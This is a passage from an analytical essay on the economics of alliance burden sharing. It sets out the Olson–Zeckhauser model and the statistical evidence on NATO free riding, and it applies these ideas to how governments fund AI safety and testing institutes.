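| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3 | 13 |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5 |
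| Norway | 5.6 | 3.9 | 11 |
| Greece | 4.3 | 4.2 | 9 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 | 2 |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 | 14 |

The rank correlation between income and defence share was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. It was statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation in the 1960 figures was 0.64, and adjusting for income per head did not weaken the result.

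With only 14 countries, removing one can change the result. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a purely national aim, and Harrison (2019), in the lecture slides *The Cold War*, treats it as the exception that proves the rule. Excluding Portugal raises the correlation to 0.73. Excluding only the United States lowers it to 0.36, which fails the test. The ranking also cannot show that Denmark spent little *because* the United States spent a lot. Later researchers tested that with data from many years.

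The United Nations was a harder case because it assesses members by a formula, so governments do not freely choose their payments. Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that small members would pay a smaller share of their assessments. Across 97 members in 1961, the correlation between GNP and the share of its normal assessment that a member paid was 0.40, significant at the 1% level. They found this especially striking because members that fall behind can lose prestige and membership rights. The correlation may not reflect free riding, though, because poor governments may have lacked the money to pay. Unlike the NATO test, this one did not control for income per head.

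The results for foreign aid were mixed. The correlation between a donor's income and the share of it given as aid was 0.77 for 1960 but 0.44 for 1962, and the latter was not quite significant with only 12 donors.

NATO allies split the cost of shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, by negotiated percentages, so each paid part of the price of every extra unit. In 1960 the United States had about 63% of the members' combined national income and accounted for 74% of their military budgets, but only 37% of the shared infrastructure bill. Smaller allies generally gave a larger share of their income to infrastructure than large ones did, the opposite of the pattern for defence as a whole. The same governments behaved differently under a different payment rule, which counts against the idea that small allies were just irresponsible. But as Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged,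 small allies had their own reasons to pay, because the facilities stood in continental Europe, became the property of the host country and brought it foreign currency.

### How well the premises fit AI safety

States that pay for AI safety choose among several goods. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, show that states contributing separately usually produce the wrong mix as well as too little. Several governments might each test the same popular models while none pays to check where chips have gone. Crowding out can also pass from one good to another. If a newcomer starts to pay for evaluations, a state that funds both evaluations and alignment research can move its evaluation money to alignment, so the newcomer's contribution leads to more alignment research.

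Contributions to evaluation roughly add up, as the model assumes, but contributions to most of the other goods do not. The exploitation hypothesis fails for weakest-link goods such as checks on chip controls, because a large state's contribution cannot make up for a small state's shortfall.

The model also assumes that every state welcomes what the others spend. This was mostly true within NATO, but AI safety work can help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues list further dangers in cooperating with one, such as exposing sensitive technology or giving it an opening to do harm. A state with these worries benefits less from others' spending than the model assumes. But in the example, the small state starts to contribute only if less than about 22% of the large state's spending is useful to it. The assumption is most likely to hold for the kinds of work that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global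 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends even to competitors, including some verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.

The costs of AI safety work are far from equal across states, since a developer's home government can often test its models for less than anyone else. Olson and Zeckhauser dropped the assumption of equal costs in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency* (1967). They argued that an alliance wastes money unless its most efficient producers specialise. The United States might supply the missiles, Britain the navy and Turkey the infantry, while an ally that was bad at all of these could export ordinary goods to the others. In AI, some states could run the large tests and others could pay them, so a state with no institute of its own might still be carrying its share.

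Governments also have to know what others spend before they can respond to it. NATO members could see each other's defence budgets, but there are no comparable accounts of AI safety spending. A finance ministry is therefore more likely to react to news that a foreign institute exists than to the institute's budget, so the exact offsets that Warr's theorem describes seem unlikely.

Bargaining may matter more in funding AI safety than it did in NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small allies usually had the advantage. America could not credibly threaten to stop defending Belgium, since it would suffer too if Belgium fell, and once the treaty was signed it could not exclude a member that paid little. Small states are similarly protected from any American threat to stop testing dangerous models, because Americans would be among the first victims. But they can still lose access to the findings,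 or to the models themselves, as Britain's testers found in September 2026. A large state can therefore make others pay for information, though hardly for safety itself.

The model treats the value a state places on the good as fixed, but in AI safety an election can change it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that new leaders often put competitiveness ahead of cooperation, and that one administration can abandon the standards its predecessor negotiated. This is a particular danger for a privileged group, whose supply depends on one member's willingness to provide the good. If that member withdrew, smaller states that had relied on it would need testers and computing power they had never paid for, and replacing these could take years.

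The model's least realistic premise is that contributors get no private benefit. Portugal's army primarily served Portugal, and a state that tests AI models learns things about the systems its own ministries and banks use that an outsider may never hear. Economists call this mix of shared and private benefits joint products. Olson and Zeckhauser recognised that private benefits make the shortfall smaller and the burdens less uneven. They suggested that allies who distrust one another may end up with larger forces than allies who agree about everything.

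## Why states pay anyway: the private returns to contributing

Portugal's heavy defence spending in 1964 does not fit the Olson–Zeckhauser model, which assumes that another ally's army could provide every benefit a country gets from its own. Later economists dropped that assumption.

### One payment, two kinds of benefit

Van Ypersele de Strihou (1967) and Sandler (1977), in *Impurity of Defense*, treated military spending as yielding several benefits at once, only some of which reach other countries. Sandler and Murdoch (2000) give examples in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*. A nuclear deterrent protects every ally. Conventional troops protect the stretch of border where they are stationed, so moving them to one ally's frontier leaves another's less well defended. The British garrison in the Falklands helps only Britain, and the troops that Greece and Turkey keep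 on Cyprus serve Greek and Turkish purposes.

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, set out the general model. Suppose each unit that a state spends gives it $\beta$ units of private benefit and adds $\gamma$ units to the total that all the allies share. The state keeps spending until

$$1 = \beta v_P + \gamma v_Q$$

where 1 is the cost of the unit, $v_P$ is what the state would pay for one more unit of the private benefit, and $v_Q$ is what it would pay for one more unit of the shared benefit. If $\beta$ is zero, this is the Olson–Zeckhauser model again. When other states spend more, $v_Q$ falls, because the state already has plenty of the shared benefit. But their spending supplies none of the private benefit, so a state that wants it has to pay.

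In the earlier example, a large state had wealth of 100 and a small one had 20. Each would have spent a tenth of its wealth if it were alone, but together the large state gave 10 and the small one gave nothing. Now let a share $s$ of each state's interest in the good be private. Its welfare becomes

$$x^{0.9} \cdot g^{0.1s} \cdot Q^{0.1(1-s)}$$

where $x$ is its own consumption, $g$ its own spending on the good and $Q$ the total that both states spend. With $s$ at zero, this is the old formula.

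| Private share $s$ | Small state gives | Large state gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0% of its wealth) | 10 (10%) | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 (3.2%) | 9.58 (9.6%) | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 (5.8%) | 9.51 (9.5%) | 10.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.61 (8.0%) | 9.68 (9.7%) | 11.3 |
| 1 | 2 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 12 |

When $s$ is a half, the last unit the small state buys is worth about 0.90 to it privately and 0.10 through the shared good. At $s = 1$ the good is entirely private, so each state buys its own and none can free ride. The example exaggerates the small state's willingness to pay, because its formula makes the first bit of private benefit extremely valuable. The small state therefore always pays something, whereas a real finance ministry might need a much larger inducement.

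Crowding out also weakens. In the pure model, the large state cuts its own spending by 90p for every pound the small state puts in. With a private share of a half, it cuts by about 42p, so making small members pay would raise more money than the pure model predicts.

Sandler and Murdoch express the private share as the ratio of excludable benefits to total benefits. The higher this ratio, the more closely each ally's burden should match the benefits it receives, because an ally cannot get the excludable benefits without paying for them. They found a statistically significant match between burdens and benefits in NATO during the 1990s. Hillison's *New Members, New Burdens* (2009) found that large members bore a larger burden than small ones in military spending and in aircraft sent on NATO missions, but that troop contributions depended on the mix of private and public benefits.

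### When others' spending encourages a state to spend

In the table, private benefits only reduce free riding. Cornes and Sandler show that private benefits can also reverse it if they and the shared benefits are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A state may then spend more because its allies do.

NATO's change of strategy in 1967 is their main example. Until then the alliance relied on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which protected every ally. Under the new doctrine of flexible response, NATO would answer an attack in proportion and escalate only if it had to, so a war would probably begin with conventional fighting in Europe. An ally that neglected its own army could become the weak point that drew an attack, and American missiles no longer made up for the neglect. Murdoch and Sandler (1982), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of NATO*,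 estimated the spending of 12 allies, and their results fitted this kind of model. Their later test on nine allies supported the more specific prediction that the new doctrine would make allies cut their own spending less, or even raise it, when others spent more.

A government's AI safety institute may be more useful to it when foreign institutes publish results that its testers can check their work against. Nobody has measured whether this is true. If it is, a new institute abroad would give the government a reason to expand its own.

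Cornes and Sandler also found that two states with the same wealth and tastes can pay very different amounts. Even without private benefits, if each reacts strongly to what it expects of the other, one may end up paying most of the bill and the other little. So a country that pays much more than a similar one does not necessarily care more about the public good.

Founding an institute is a yes-or-no choice, at least at the start. *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, describes a game in which each of two countries can defend either the whole region or just its own territory. Defending the region costs $C$ and gives each country a benefit of $B$, and they split the cost if both do it. If $B$ is 8 and $C$ is 10, neither country will defend the region alone, since it would spend 10 to gain 8.

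If any country that takes part also gets a private return of 3, going alone is worth 8 − 10 + 3 = 1, so one country will do it. Its neighbour then gets 8 by staying out and only 8 − 5 + 3 = 6 by joining, so it stays out. Both take part only if the return exceeds 5, half the cost. On these numbers, a modest private return would produce one institute and one free rider, and a larger one would produce two institutes.

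### Club goods and exclusion

Private benefits can reduce free riding, and so can withholding the shared benefit from anyone who does not pay. A club good, such as a swimming pool with a membership fee, is one that members can share with little or no loss to each other until it becomes crowded, and that they can stop everyone else from using. Sandler and Cauley (1975) argued in *On the Economic Theory of Alliances* that some military spending is an impure public good because allies can divide it up and withhold it. Sandler, Cauley and Forbes (1980) defended the theory of clubs as suitable for studying alliances in *In Defense of a Collective Goods Theory of Alliances*.

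The two-state example shows how much exclusion can change. In the version with no private benefit, the small state enjoys the large one's 10 units for nothing. If the large state could shut it out, the small state would have to buy its own protection, and would choose 2 units. It would pay up to 4.9, nearly a quarter of its wealth, for access to the 10 instead, so a fee of 2 would leave it much better off than being shut out.

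Some research on alliances suggests, indirectly, that allies pay less when they worry less about being excluded or abandoned. According to E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?*, some scholars find that states free ride more when their ally is a democracy, because they trust democracies more to keep their promises.

However, when a benefit costs nothing to share, excluding a state destroys value without saving any money. In AI safety, exclusion could also harm the members, because a country that cannot see test results may let its companies release a dangerous model. Exclusion therefore makes much more sense for findings, access to models and expert staff time than for warnings about imminent danger.

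How many members a club should admit depends on what it shares. Sandler and Murdoch point out that deterrence can protect any number of allies but troops can't, so the burden a new ally adds depends on the length of exposed border it brings. Institutes that only exchange reports could likewise admit members with almost no added burden. If they also promised to test each member's systems, every new member would take up the testers' time.

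Some members are worth more to a club than others. Sandler and Murdoch imagine three square countries in a row, where each side of a country costs 1 to guard. Separately they pay 4 each, or 12 in all. As allies they leave the two shared borders unguarded and pay 8. They save this money only if the middle country joins, which gives it a strong bargaining position. In a testing club, the country where the leading developers are based may have similar bargaining power, because it can ask them to withhold new models from the other members' testers.

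### What a state gets from its own institute

A state that can evaluate AI models gains at least five private returns. Its testers may see new models before the public does, and its government gains staff who understand the technology. It has something to offer when countries negotiate technical standards. It may attract companies that want to work near competent testers or sell products those testers have examined. It can also look for the weaknesses that matter to its own power grid, banks and ministries, which is more valuable the more exposed the state is to a threat. Donors that earmark money for a particular project are often buying a private return too.

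Official statements of purpose by the United States and Britain are a rough check on this list.

| Private return | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Agreements with leading developers | Joint testing with developers |
| Trained staff | Little mention | Understanding AI as a condition of national capacity |
| Influence over standards | "Dominance" of international standards | Not mentioned |
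| Attracting industry | Adoption of American AI abroad | Prosperity at home |
| Defence of its own systems | Cyber, biological and chemical threats | Cyber attacks, weapons and crime |

American officials openly acknowledge most of these returns. NIST (2026) describes agreements that gave the American centre, then named CAISI, privileged access to models before and after release. These agreements let it share test results with developers confidentially and waived the terms of service so that its testers could attack the models' safeguards. Other agreements gave it access to private benchmarks. The centre also chairs a task force through which it passes findings to other American security agencies.

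*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) justified a proposed increase in the centre's budget as a way to speed up global adoption of American AI and America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". NIST still lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among the tasks of the centre, now called CAISI. The centre's mission also includes testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and most of that work could help other countries, but the reasons officials give for it are mainly national.

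Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which was partly a change of emphasis. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected what the team had always done. He said that the institute worked on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it did not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counted as bias. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. He presented national security as necessary for the prosperity that the government hoped AI would bring.

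Kyle also promised to share the institute's research "with our allies". When Britain founded the institute in 2023, it spoke more broadly of sharing information with other countries. If the government took the narrower wording literally, some of the institute's findings would become club goods, though the institute still gives its evaluation software to anyone.

The American statements add knowledge about a rival to the list of returns. CAISI's mission includes assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. In Cornes and Sandler's theory, a state's private benefit takes nothing from other states, as when a garrison protects only its own island. Dominating a standard is different because only one country can do it, so two governments could both spend more on their institutes to influence the same standard and leave the world no safer.

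Statements of purpose are weak evidence of motive, because officials have good reason to stress the benefits to their own country when asking a legislature for money and their country's contribution when speaking at an international summit. The two countries are also only two of the ten members of the network of institutes. Kenya's government, which has no leading developer to strike a deal with, presumably expects different returns than the United States does.

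### Whether private purposes distort the work

If governments pay for the private returns, they may choose the work with the highest private return rather than the work that other states need. In the formula, this is a fall in $\gamma$, the part of each unit of spending that others share. Spending can then rise while the shared benefit shrinks. Gates and Szakal's request would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million. Other states would be better off only if the shared part of each dollar stayed above about 39% of its previous level.

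There are signs of such a fall in the United States. In June 2026, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026). Citing two unnamed former officials, it also reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money.

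The White House has also not released its voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models, which it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, even though it had reached an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

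According to NIST's listings, the centre did publish an assessment of GLM-5.2 after the June order. The Chinese company Z.ai released this open-weight model on 16 June. A report on a competitor's product serves American interests more obviously than a report on an American one. The assessment is also useful to other countries, since anyone can download GLM-5.2, but it gives them no official American view of the models that many of them use most.

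But if states did not do this work out of self-interest, they might not do it at all. In the example, the small state contributes nothing until it has a private reason to. Testers whom a government hires for its own security can later help other countries, and some of the benefit spreads abroad whatever the government intends, as it did when OpenAI repaired the flaws that American testers had found in ChatGPT Agent.

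Testing AI models well also sometimes requires secrecy. In October 2026 CAISSI and the company Scale AI produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale kept the questions private because models learn to do well on tests that circulate widely, but the main findings were public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that about 30 models averaged roughly 50% accuracy and usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. A foreign regulator can act on those findings without seeing the questions. The government chose chemistry for its own national security reasons, but other countries also worry about chemical weapons.

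CAISI also continues to share its methods. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. Another government could use the finished guide as easily as an American agency.

The reply is convincing for methods and for flaws that a single company can fix. It is much less convincing for findings about open-weight models, which no company can recall, because the countries that most need a warning depend on a government that gains little by giving one.

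## Whether NATO allies free ride: the statistical evidence

If private returns give states a reason to pay, NATO's members should free ride only in part. Some researchers test this by comparing allies to see whether small ones spend a lower share of GDP than large ones, as the exploitation hypothesis predicts. Others follow each ally over many years to see whether it spends less when the rest spend more, which is free riding in the strict sense.

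An alliance can show one pattern without the other. Suppose the United States raises its spending and every other ally responds by cutting its own by 5%. All of them are free riding, but the small allies' burdens have not fallen relative to Germany's or Britain's.

### Whether small allies carry lighter burdens

The correlation of 0.49 that Olson and Zeckhauser found between an ally's income and its defence share in 1964 did not last. Sandler and Shimizu review the later tests in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*. Sandler and Forbes found a significant correlation up to 1966 and after that only in 1973. Khanna and Sandler extended the test to 1992 and found none after 1966, and Sandler and Murdoch found none between 1988 and 1999. The usual explanation is NATO's change of doctrine in 1967, which gave each ally more reason to pay for its own army.

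Sandler and Shimizu repeated the test for each year from 1999 to 2010. They also used a wider measure of burden, which added UN peacekeeping payments and foreign aid to defence spending. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with GDP in selected years.

| Year | Defence share of GDP | Defence share, allowing for income per head | Defence, peacekeeping and aid as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
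| 1999 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 2004 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 2007 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2009 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 2010 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Only the 0.39 and the 0.54 are significant at the 5% level. The jump in 2010 came from poorer allies cutting their budgets sharply while the United States, Britain and France kept theirs high. Latvia's defence spending fell from 2.63% of GDP to 1.15% in one year. But Latvia had just been through a severe recession, which could explain the cut without any free riding.

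Plümper and Neumayer (2015) argue in *Free-riding in alliances* that even a strong correlation would be weak evidence of free riding. The United States has troops in 150 countries and about 80% of the world's aircraft carriers, while Denmark's military interests hardly extend beyond the North Atlantic and north-western Europe, so the United States would outspend Denmark even if NATO did not exist. Allies also differ in whether they use conscripts, and West Germany had a history that set it apart from the others.

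In 1994, Oneal and Diehl tried to measure and allow for these differences by counting the military disputes each ally had taken part in over the previous five years. The effect of a country's size on its burden fell from 0.21 before 1968 to 0.05 afterwards, though it remained significant. Plümper and Neumayer object that states spend most of their military budgets on deterring wars, so a count of disputes misses most of America's interests abroad.

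The lack of a correlation doesn't rule out free riding either. Greece and Turkey were fairly poor but spent heavily on defense because of their rivalry with each other. Many of the countries that joined after 1999 initially spent about 2% of GDP to fit into NATO's military structure. Either group's spending could hide a real tendency for small allies to rely on large ones.

Sandler and Shimizu also compared each ally's share of NATO's spending with its share of the benefits. They estimated each ally's share of the benefits by averaging its shares of the alliance's GDP, population, exposed borders and terrorist attacks. The two shares matched until about 2002 but not afterward. The American share of spending rose from 55.5% in 1999 to 68.4% in 2010, while its estimated share of benefits varied between about a fifth and a third with no clear trend.

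The measure of benefits is crude. Canada's share of NATO's benefits came out at about 17%, mostly because of its long coastline, when it was paying about 2% of the costs. Greece's share rose from 5% to 13% in one year because of attacks on its soil. Sandler and Shimizu advise discounting part of America's apparent overpayment, since the United States has commitments unrelated to NATO. Their result is good evidence that American spending diverged from the other allies' after 2001, but it does not show that the others spent less because the United States spent more.

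### Whether allies cut spending when others raise theirs

Testing for a response requires a regression, which estimates how one quantity moves with several others at once. A typical version for NATO is

$$\ln m_{it} = \alpha_i + \phi \ln m_{i,t-1} + \rho \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} \ln m_{jt} + \beta \ln y_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $m_{it}$ is ally $i$'s military spending in year $t$, $y_{it}$ is its GDP and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of spending the equation leaves unexplained. The constant $\alpha_i$ captures the effect of everything fixed about a country, such as its coastline or a permanent quarrel with a neighbour. The equation therefore compares each country with itself in other years, which removes much of the difficulty of comparing Denmark with the United States. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much this year's budget depends on last year's.

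The sum in the middle is the spending of all the other allies, each weighted by $w_{ij}$. A common weight is the inverse of the distance between capitals, which assumes that a nearby army is more useful. An ally whose capital is 500 km away then counts four times as much as one 2,000 km away. If the coefficient $\rho$ is negative, ally $i$ spends less when the others spend more, which researchers call free riding, and if it is positive, the ally spends more when they do.

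Two things make $\rho$ hard to estimate. Allies set their budgets at about the same time and may be reacting to one another, so an ordinary regression cannot separate cause from effect, and researchers use special estimators instead. Allies also react to the same events, such as a Russian invasion, which makes all of them spend more. This looks like mutual encouragement and can mask free riding, so most studies control for time trends or a measure of the threat.

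George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, estimated equations of this kind for the whole period, for 1991–2015 and for 1999–2015. Some versions weighted allies' spending by distance, and others weighted it by shared borders and added American spending. Free riding was prevalent in all three periods. When they extended the data back to 1950, the location of an ally's spending mattered only after 1974. This fits NATO's growing reliance on conventional troops, which mostly protect nearby territory.

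These results cover years when the correlation between allies' size and burden had disappeared. Both findings can be true if allies of all sizes relied on one another to a similar degree.

### How large the effect is

A significant negative coefficient shows that some free riding exists, but not how much. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis estimated the amount for 27 allies in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, using data from 1975 to 2021. They used an equation like the one above, including the term for the previous year's budget, which earlier studies of this type had left out.

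Defence budgets change slowly because governments pay soldiers and honour contracts year after year. An equation without a term for this persistence attributes some of it to the influence of allies. When the term was left out, a 1% rise in the other allies' spending appeared to lower an ally's own spending by 0.046% in the same year. When it was included, the fall was only 0.016%.

But a cut that lasts has a larger effect over time. In Kuokštytė and Kuokštis's estimates, a permanent 1% rise in the others' spending leads to a cumulative fall of between 0.21% and 0.31% over 15 years, depending on the period. A simplified calculation shows how the small yearly effect grows. If 98% of each year's reduction carries over into the next budget and the ally makes a fresh cut of 0.016% every year, the total after 15 years is

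$$0.016 \times \frac{1 - 0.98^{15}}{1 - 0.98} \approx 0.21\%$$

Kuokštytė and Kuokštis describe this as more substantial free riding than earlier work had found, but it is still very small compared with what the pure public good model predicts. In the earlier example, a state cut its own contribution by 90p for every extra pound from others. At that rate, an ally supplying a tenth of NATO's total would respond to a 1% rise by the rest by cutting its own budget by about 8%. The measured response, even after 15 years, is less than a twentieth of that, and would cancel only about 3p of each extra pound the others spent.

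Kuokštytė and Kuokštis's main finding held when they removed the United States from the data, and when they put it back and treated it as every ally's nearest neighbour. It also held when they added Russian spending, and when they added what host countries pay towards American bases as a rough measure of American pressure. They acknowledge that a negative response is only one way to detect free riding and can have another cause. If Belgium buys fewer minesweepers because the Dutch have bought more, the two may have agreed to specialise, which saves them both money.

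George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, divided allies' defense spending from 1991 to 2022 into equipment, operations and maintenance, personnel, and infrastructure. Free riding was strongest for equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, personnel, and infrastructure. This order makes sense because one ally's fighter aircraft can replace another's, whereas an airfield in Norway is too far away to serve aircraft that need to land in Greece. Free riding on equipment declined after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

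### Matching the superpowers

Plümper and Neumayer asked the more demanding question of whether the smaller allies kept up. They studied 12 of them from 1956 to 1988, using growth rates instead of levels of spending because a superpower's worldwide interests explain the size of its budget better than its growth in a particular year. For each ally, they estimated one response to the growth of American spending and another to the growth of Soviet spending in years when it exceeded the American rate. They included the second because an ally could also contribute by making up for slower American growth. They called an ally a free rider if its two responses added up to less than 1.

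| Ally | Response to American growth | Response to faster Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
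| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

Every ally except Portugal fell short. Portugal was a dictatorship for most of the period, and in its democratic years it would have counted as a free rider too. The result for West Germany was uncertain, because it no longer fell short when Plümper and Neumayer left out the years of the Vietnam War.

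An ally's size made no difference to its responsiveness. Norway and Denmark, two of the smaller economies, were among the most responsive allies, and Britain and France were the least responsive. The correlation between GDP and responsiveness was 0.10, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance 76% of the time. How close an ally was to the Soviet bloc did make a difference.

Britain's position at the bottom probably has causes besides free riding, since it was giving up its overseas commitments in these years. When Plümper and Neumayer allowed each country its own long-term trend, the British sum rose from −0.36 to about −0.20, still far short of 1. Leaving out the Vietnam War, when American budgets grew for reasons that did not concern Europe, changed the conclusion only for West Germany. They acknowledge that an ally could pass their test despite free riding from the start,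 if it began with a very small army and then matched American growth exactly.

The standard is also much stricter than the usual definition of free riding. An ally that raised its spending by 5% when the United States raised its own by 10% would fail, though it had increased its contribution. When considering only the response to growth in American spending, Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Turkey were the only allies with a clearly negative response, while Canada and Portugal had a clearly positive one. So "most allies free rode" is a fair summary of Plümper and Neumayer's results on their own definition, but only a third clearly spent less in response to the United States.

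### Where the results conflict

Palmer reached a more favourable conclusion about the European allies in 1990. He found that they raised their defence share when the Americans raised theirs, though by less than one for one, and that the larger allies responded more strongly. He attributed this to bargaining, because allies who expect to deal with each other for decades have a reason to be seen contributing. The Olson–Zeckhauser model leaves out this incentive.

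Palmer found that allies spent more when the United States did, while George and Sandler found that an ally spent less when its allies as a whole spent more. Both findings may be right, because the United States could reward or punish an ally and most other allies could not. But Palmer used levels of spending and left out Soviet spending, so some of the positive response he found may come from Western governments reacting to the same threat.

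Palmer found that small allies free ride more than large ones, but Plümper and Neumayer found that they do not. NATO is poorly suited to settling this, since it has only one dominant member and had no more than 16 members until 1999. Joshua Alley therefore looked at other alliances in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (2021). According to PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, Alley examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and compared changes in military spending among members with large and small shares of the alliance's GDP. He found little sign that states with a small share free ride. The Statecraft Lab (2021), Alley's research group, suggests this may be because alliance security is less of a public good than the theory assumes and because allies bargain over what each will pay.

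Alley's sample is much broader than that of any NATO study, but free riding is harder in many of its alliances than in NATO, because a small state cannot save much by relying on a partner that is nearly as weak or might not come to its defence. His finding is therefore strong evidence against a general law that small allies exploit large ones. It is weaker evidence about groups in which one member supplies most of the good, as may be the case in AI safety.

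### The spending pledges and current figures

In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the allies pledged at a summit in Wales to move towards spending 2% of GDP on defence within ten years, a fifth of it on equipment. Only Greece, Britain and the United States were above 2% then. *NATO Defense Spending in 2023*, by Dorn, Potrafke and Schlepper, reports that by 2021 eight of the 29 members with armed forces were above 2% and eleven were still below 1.5%.

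In The Hague in 2025, the allies replaced the 2% target with a target of 5% by 2035. This consists of 3.5% for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and 1.5% for related spending, such as protecting networks and infrastructure. Members must submit yearly plans and will review the target in 2029. Spain negotiated an exemption, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026).

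NATO published its latest estimates in July 2026. The table combines figures from Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) with Slovenia's from ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026).

| Country | Core defence, % of GDP, 2026 estimate |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33 |
| Estonia | 5.1 |
| Latvia | 4.92 |
| Poland | 4.68 |
| Greece | 3.65 |
| United States | 3.17 |
| Germany | 2.69 |
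| United Kingdom | 2.56 |
| France | 2.22 |
| Italy | 2.1 |
| Portugal | 2.1 |
| Belgium | 2.0 |
| Slovenia | 1.61 |

The three Baltic states have some of the smallest economies in the alliance and carry the heaviest defence burdens, the reverse of the pattern Olson and Zeckhauser found for 1964. But Slovenia also has a small economy and ranks at the bottom. The size of a country's economy is now a poor predictor of its defence share, and nearness to Russia is a much better one.

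European NATO members and Canada together expect to spend $634 billion on defence in 2026, compared with $850 billion for the United States, according to Tu.no's *Rapport* (2026). Their spending would be 11% higher than in 2025, after a 19% rise the year before. ICDS puts their share of NATO's total at 42.7%, up from 30.3% in 2021.

American spending has meanwhile declined from 3.71% of GDP in 2014 to about 3.2% (Jassem 2026, *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence?*). *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* (The Brussels Times) reports that American spending fell slightly in dollars that year while European spending rose fast. Taken alone, this is the pattern that free riding by the United States would produce. But a single year of low spending cannot establish that either the United States or Europe is free riding.

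### Whether targets and American pressure worked

Countries faced no penalty for missing the Wales pledge. Becker (2024), in *Pledge and Forget?*, tested whether it raised spending anyway by comparing Denmark and Norway, which were NATO members, with Finland and Sweden, which were not members at the time. All four saw the same events in Crimea, so if Danish and Norwegian spending rose more, the pledge is a likely reason. Becker concludes that it did raise spending, particularly on equipment, because NATO gives governments ways to press one another over their defence plans in public and in private. The comparison is sensible but small, and Finland and Sweden also differed from their neighbours in having no allies bound to defend them.

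The timing suggests that the war in Ukraine raised defence spending much more than the pledge did. According to CSIS, spending by the European members and Canada rose by 33% in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and by 54% between 2022 and 2025. That is an average of about 3.6% a year under the pledge alone and about 15.5% a year after Russia's full-scale invasion.

States also had a say in what they promised and whether they complied. Poast, Becker and Haesebrouck, in *Setting Targets*, compare the Wales pledge to an environmental treaty, which appeals most to countries that suffer badly from pollution and can cut it cheaply. They found that an ally's vulnerability and the cost of reaching the target affected how early it agreed and how well it complied. So allies were already inclined to do some of the spending that looks like obedience to the target.

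The equipment target seems to have changed budgets more than the overall spending target did at first. On average, allies spent 13% of their defence budgets on equipment in 2014 and nearly 32% in 2025. This was also the category in which George and Sandler found less free riding after 2014. The two findings are consistent, but the war gave allies reasons to buy weapons regardless of the target.

A target also gives governments a reason to report that they have met it. NATO's annual report, published in March 2026, stated that every ally had reached 2% in 2025. DW noted that ten countries had filed figures between 2.00% and 2.05%. When NATO replaced planned spending with actual spending in July, three of the ten had missed the target: the Czech Republic had spent 1.86%, Slovenia 1.57% and Albania 1.48%.

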